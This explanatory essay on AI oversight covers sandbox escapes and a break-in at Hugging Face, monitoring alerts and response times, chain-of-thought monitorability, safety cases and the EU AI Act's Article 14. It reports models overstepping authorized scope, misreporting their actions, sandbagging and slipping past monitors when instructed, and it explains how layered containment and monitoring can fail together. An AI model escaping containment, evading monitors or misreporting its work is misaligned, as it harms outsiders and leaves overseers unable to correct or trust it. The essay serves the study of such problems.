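In October OpenAI reported a different kind of replay. The previous July, some of its agents had escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026), OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape in the recording, and more than 30 hours before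 the break-in. A recording repeats the same actions every time, so chance is less of a problem here, but a recording can't show what the agents would have done if someone had tried to stop them.

An incident in September was a better test because nobody had planned it. During training, a model reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the model had already got out. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and that it has built a control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

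### When written reasoning reveals less

A language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, is some of the most useful evidence a monitor has. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model is more monitorable if it writes that it intends to cheat than if it cheats without mentioning it.

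When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text.

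These results mostly show what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring, and don't establish that it does so on its own initiative. But they make the favourable evidence about its alignment harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If both models misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags for equally bad behaviour. Astra was also better at staying within its authorised scope in a separate set of alignment tests, so OpenAI's claim about its alignment doesn't depend only on the flags.

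Training can make this problem worse. If a grader sees a model's reasoning and penalises plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that OpenAI's training guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders. This keeps the reasoning more useful as evidence, because training puts less pressure on the model to produce reasoning that looks good.

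### The case for a model's safety

A developer can review an agent's work only after the agent has started working. To decide whether to train or release a model at all, the developer needs evidence about how it will behave in situations it hasn't met. A *safety case* is one way to organise this evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

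On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier (most advanced) model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI called that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, making it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

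The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks. They should also set limits on how often a model can recognise that it is being tested, and stop training if it exceeds them. To find gaps in the sandbox, they should have versions of the model attack it. They should store the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and run a live monitor that can pause training automatically.

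These layers support one another. Suppose a model tries to escape in one training run in 100, the sandbox fails to stop one attempt in ten, and the monitor misses one escape in ten. If the failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in one run in 10,000. But a model skilled enough to get out of the sandbox may also be good at avoiding notice. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, the figure rises to one in 2,000. A safety case therefore has to cover both how good each safeguard is and whether one ability could defeat several of them.

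Such a case can succeed without showing what the model's goal is, because containment limits what a model with a bad goal can do. Containment is harder once people use the model for practical work, since an agent with no access to email or company files isn't much use. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), thought they would greatly improve on current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out, but wasn't sure they would be enough. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, and another before public release.

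### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

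Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that the new model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. According to the article, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A user wants an agent to try another route when a web page fails to load, but not when a colleague has refused it access to a file, though both may look to the agent like obstacles to finishing the task.

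The misreporting also weakens oversight, because an overseer who relies on an agent's summary will miss whatever the summary leaves out. Overseers therefore need an independent record of the agent's actions. An agent that exceeds its scope is much easier to correct if it reports doing so.

The decision shows that tests before release can expose an unwanted tendency and that a developer may act on the result, at some commercial cost. But passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured the long-running model's worst behaviour, which appeared only in use. Even a large test can miss a rare problem. A model that goes outside its scope on 0.3% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of staying within it on all of 1,000 test tasks. At 100,000 tasks a day, that rate would mean 300 violations daily. This calculation assumes that the test tasks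 resemble the real ones and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

OpenAI plans to use the same base model for later versions and to train it further with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026). If the next version passes the tests Astra failed, it may have learned to stay within its scope generally or only in situations like those tests. OpenAI would need new kinds of tasks to tell the difference, just as the CoinRun researchers had to move the coin.

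### Predictable to whom?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to forecast its behaviour across many tasks, while a mortgage applicant needs to know how the bank's system will treat one application. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the applicant's need with legal precedent. They note that an engineer might find precedent baffling because it ties the future to the past when better methods may be available. They answer that a legal system gives people a stable environment in which to plan their lives, and doesn't necessarily exist to produce the best result in every case.

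Suppose a bank retrains its lending system every month, and each version predicts defaults slightly better than the last. A couple spends a year paying off a credit card because the old version marked them down for the debt. When they apply again, the new version gives more weight to how long they have been in their jobs, and it rejects them. The system has improved by the bank's measure, but the couple's preparation was wasted. A bank that wanted to follow precedent would announce changes in advance or apply the old rules to people who had relied on them, and would accept a few more defaults as a result.

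Predictable decisions can still be unfair. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a rejected applicant who sues a bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that its algorithm is not given applicants' race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when someone submits ten applications that seem equally good, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. An auditor may discover that the algorithm uses applicants' addresses if it is a decision tree, which is a readable series of questions, but the reason may be almost impossible to find if it is a complicated neural network. Each rejection could look reasonable when reviewed on its own, so the overseer has to compare decisions across applicants.

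The user of a research agent needs much less detail about individual steps. A mathematician who asks for a proof can be happily surprised by every line, provided the proof is valid and the agent stays within the limits on where it may look for help. Outsiders mostly need to know that the agent will stay within those limits. Hugging Face had no reason to care how OpenAI's agents approached their test as long as they stayed out of its systems. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who weren't passengers.

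### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for AI systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as judging whether people are creditworthy. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also remain aware that people tend to trust automated recommendations too much. They must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system safely.

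Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require overseers to predict a system's steps or, generally, to approve each one. The main exception is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight under Article 14 among the duties affected by the original proposal. According to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, the adopted version applies the rules to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*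 (2026) gives August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to other EU safety laws.

The power to override a system is useful only if people are willing to use it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that an official who wrongly overrides an AI system will take the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad decision can blame the system. Suppose a loan officer thinks the system has wrongly rejected an applicant. If the officer approves the loan and the borrower defaults, the bank will know whose decision it was. If the officer lets the rejection stand and the applicant would have repaid, nobody will find out. Training staff about excessive trust in machines doesn't remove this incentive. A bank would have to examine how its officers handle disputed cases, including the rejections they leave alone.

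### Would a verified goal be enough?

People who accept unpredictable steps argue that the steps matter little once the goal is known to be right. Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree, provided the procedure for verifying the goal is trustworthy. Overseers who allow only steps they could have foreseen give up much of what a more capable system could contribute. OpenAI partly shares this emphasis on goals, calling alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection.

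The opposing view is that no current method can verify a goal well enough, so people must be able to review the steps. A good deal of evidence supports this. Perfect performance in training can fit several goals, as CoinRun showed, and even the most successful attempts to read plans inside a network involved small puzzles whose solutions the researchers already knew. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it restricts what its models can reach and trains frontier models without live internet access.

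OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, verifying an AI's goal wouldn't be enough, even if someone could do it. The essay proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on monitorability. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring needed at each stage.

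OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds by *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces, so lower is better. Companies can compare their figures only if they test on the same text and calculate in the same way. The number also measures ability and not intentions, so the protection would have to come from the monitorability tests. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal too. It says that pausing its own work in September had a real competitive cost, and common standards would impose similar costs on its rivals.

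The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a step that is impossible to predict can still be easy to review. Someone can therefore require that steps be reviewable without also requiring that they be predictable. Nobody could have predicted each line of the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, for example, but mathematicians can check whether each line follows. Similarly, staff can review an agent's unexpected change to a program before the change goes into use.

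The disagreement becomes serious when the reviewer can't tell a brilliant step from a harmful one. If Anna could veto Deep Blue's moves, she would reject a queen sacrifice whose point she couldn't see, and Deep Blue would lose a game it could have won. If she approved every move she didn't understand, her veto would offer no protection. In chess she might reasonably trust the machine, because its goal is known and the worst result is a lost game. Neither condition holds for an agent with access to a hospital's records, so refusing a step nobody can explain is usually the better choice, even though it will sometimes prevent a good result.

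That policy will have greater drawbacks as models become more capable, because reviewers will understand fewer of their steps, and the models' written reasoning may reveal less about those steps, as it did with Astra. OpenAI's report on Astra concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't depend on a model's written reasoning. Methods that could reliably detect a harmful plan in a model's internal activity would help reviewers judge steps they can't follow. They would also provide much of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky's verification requires, so both sides of the dispute have reason to want this research.
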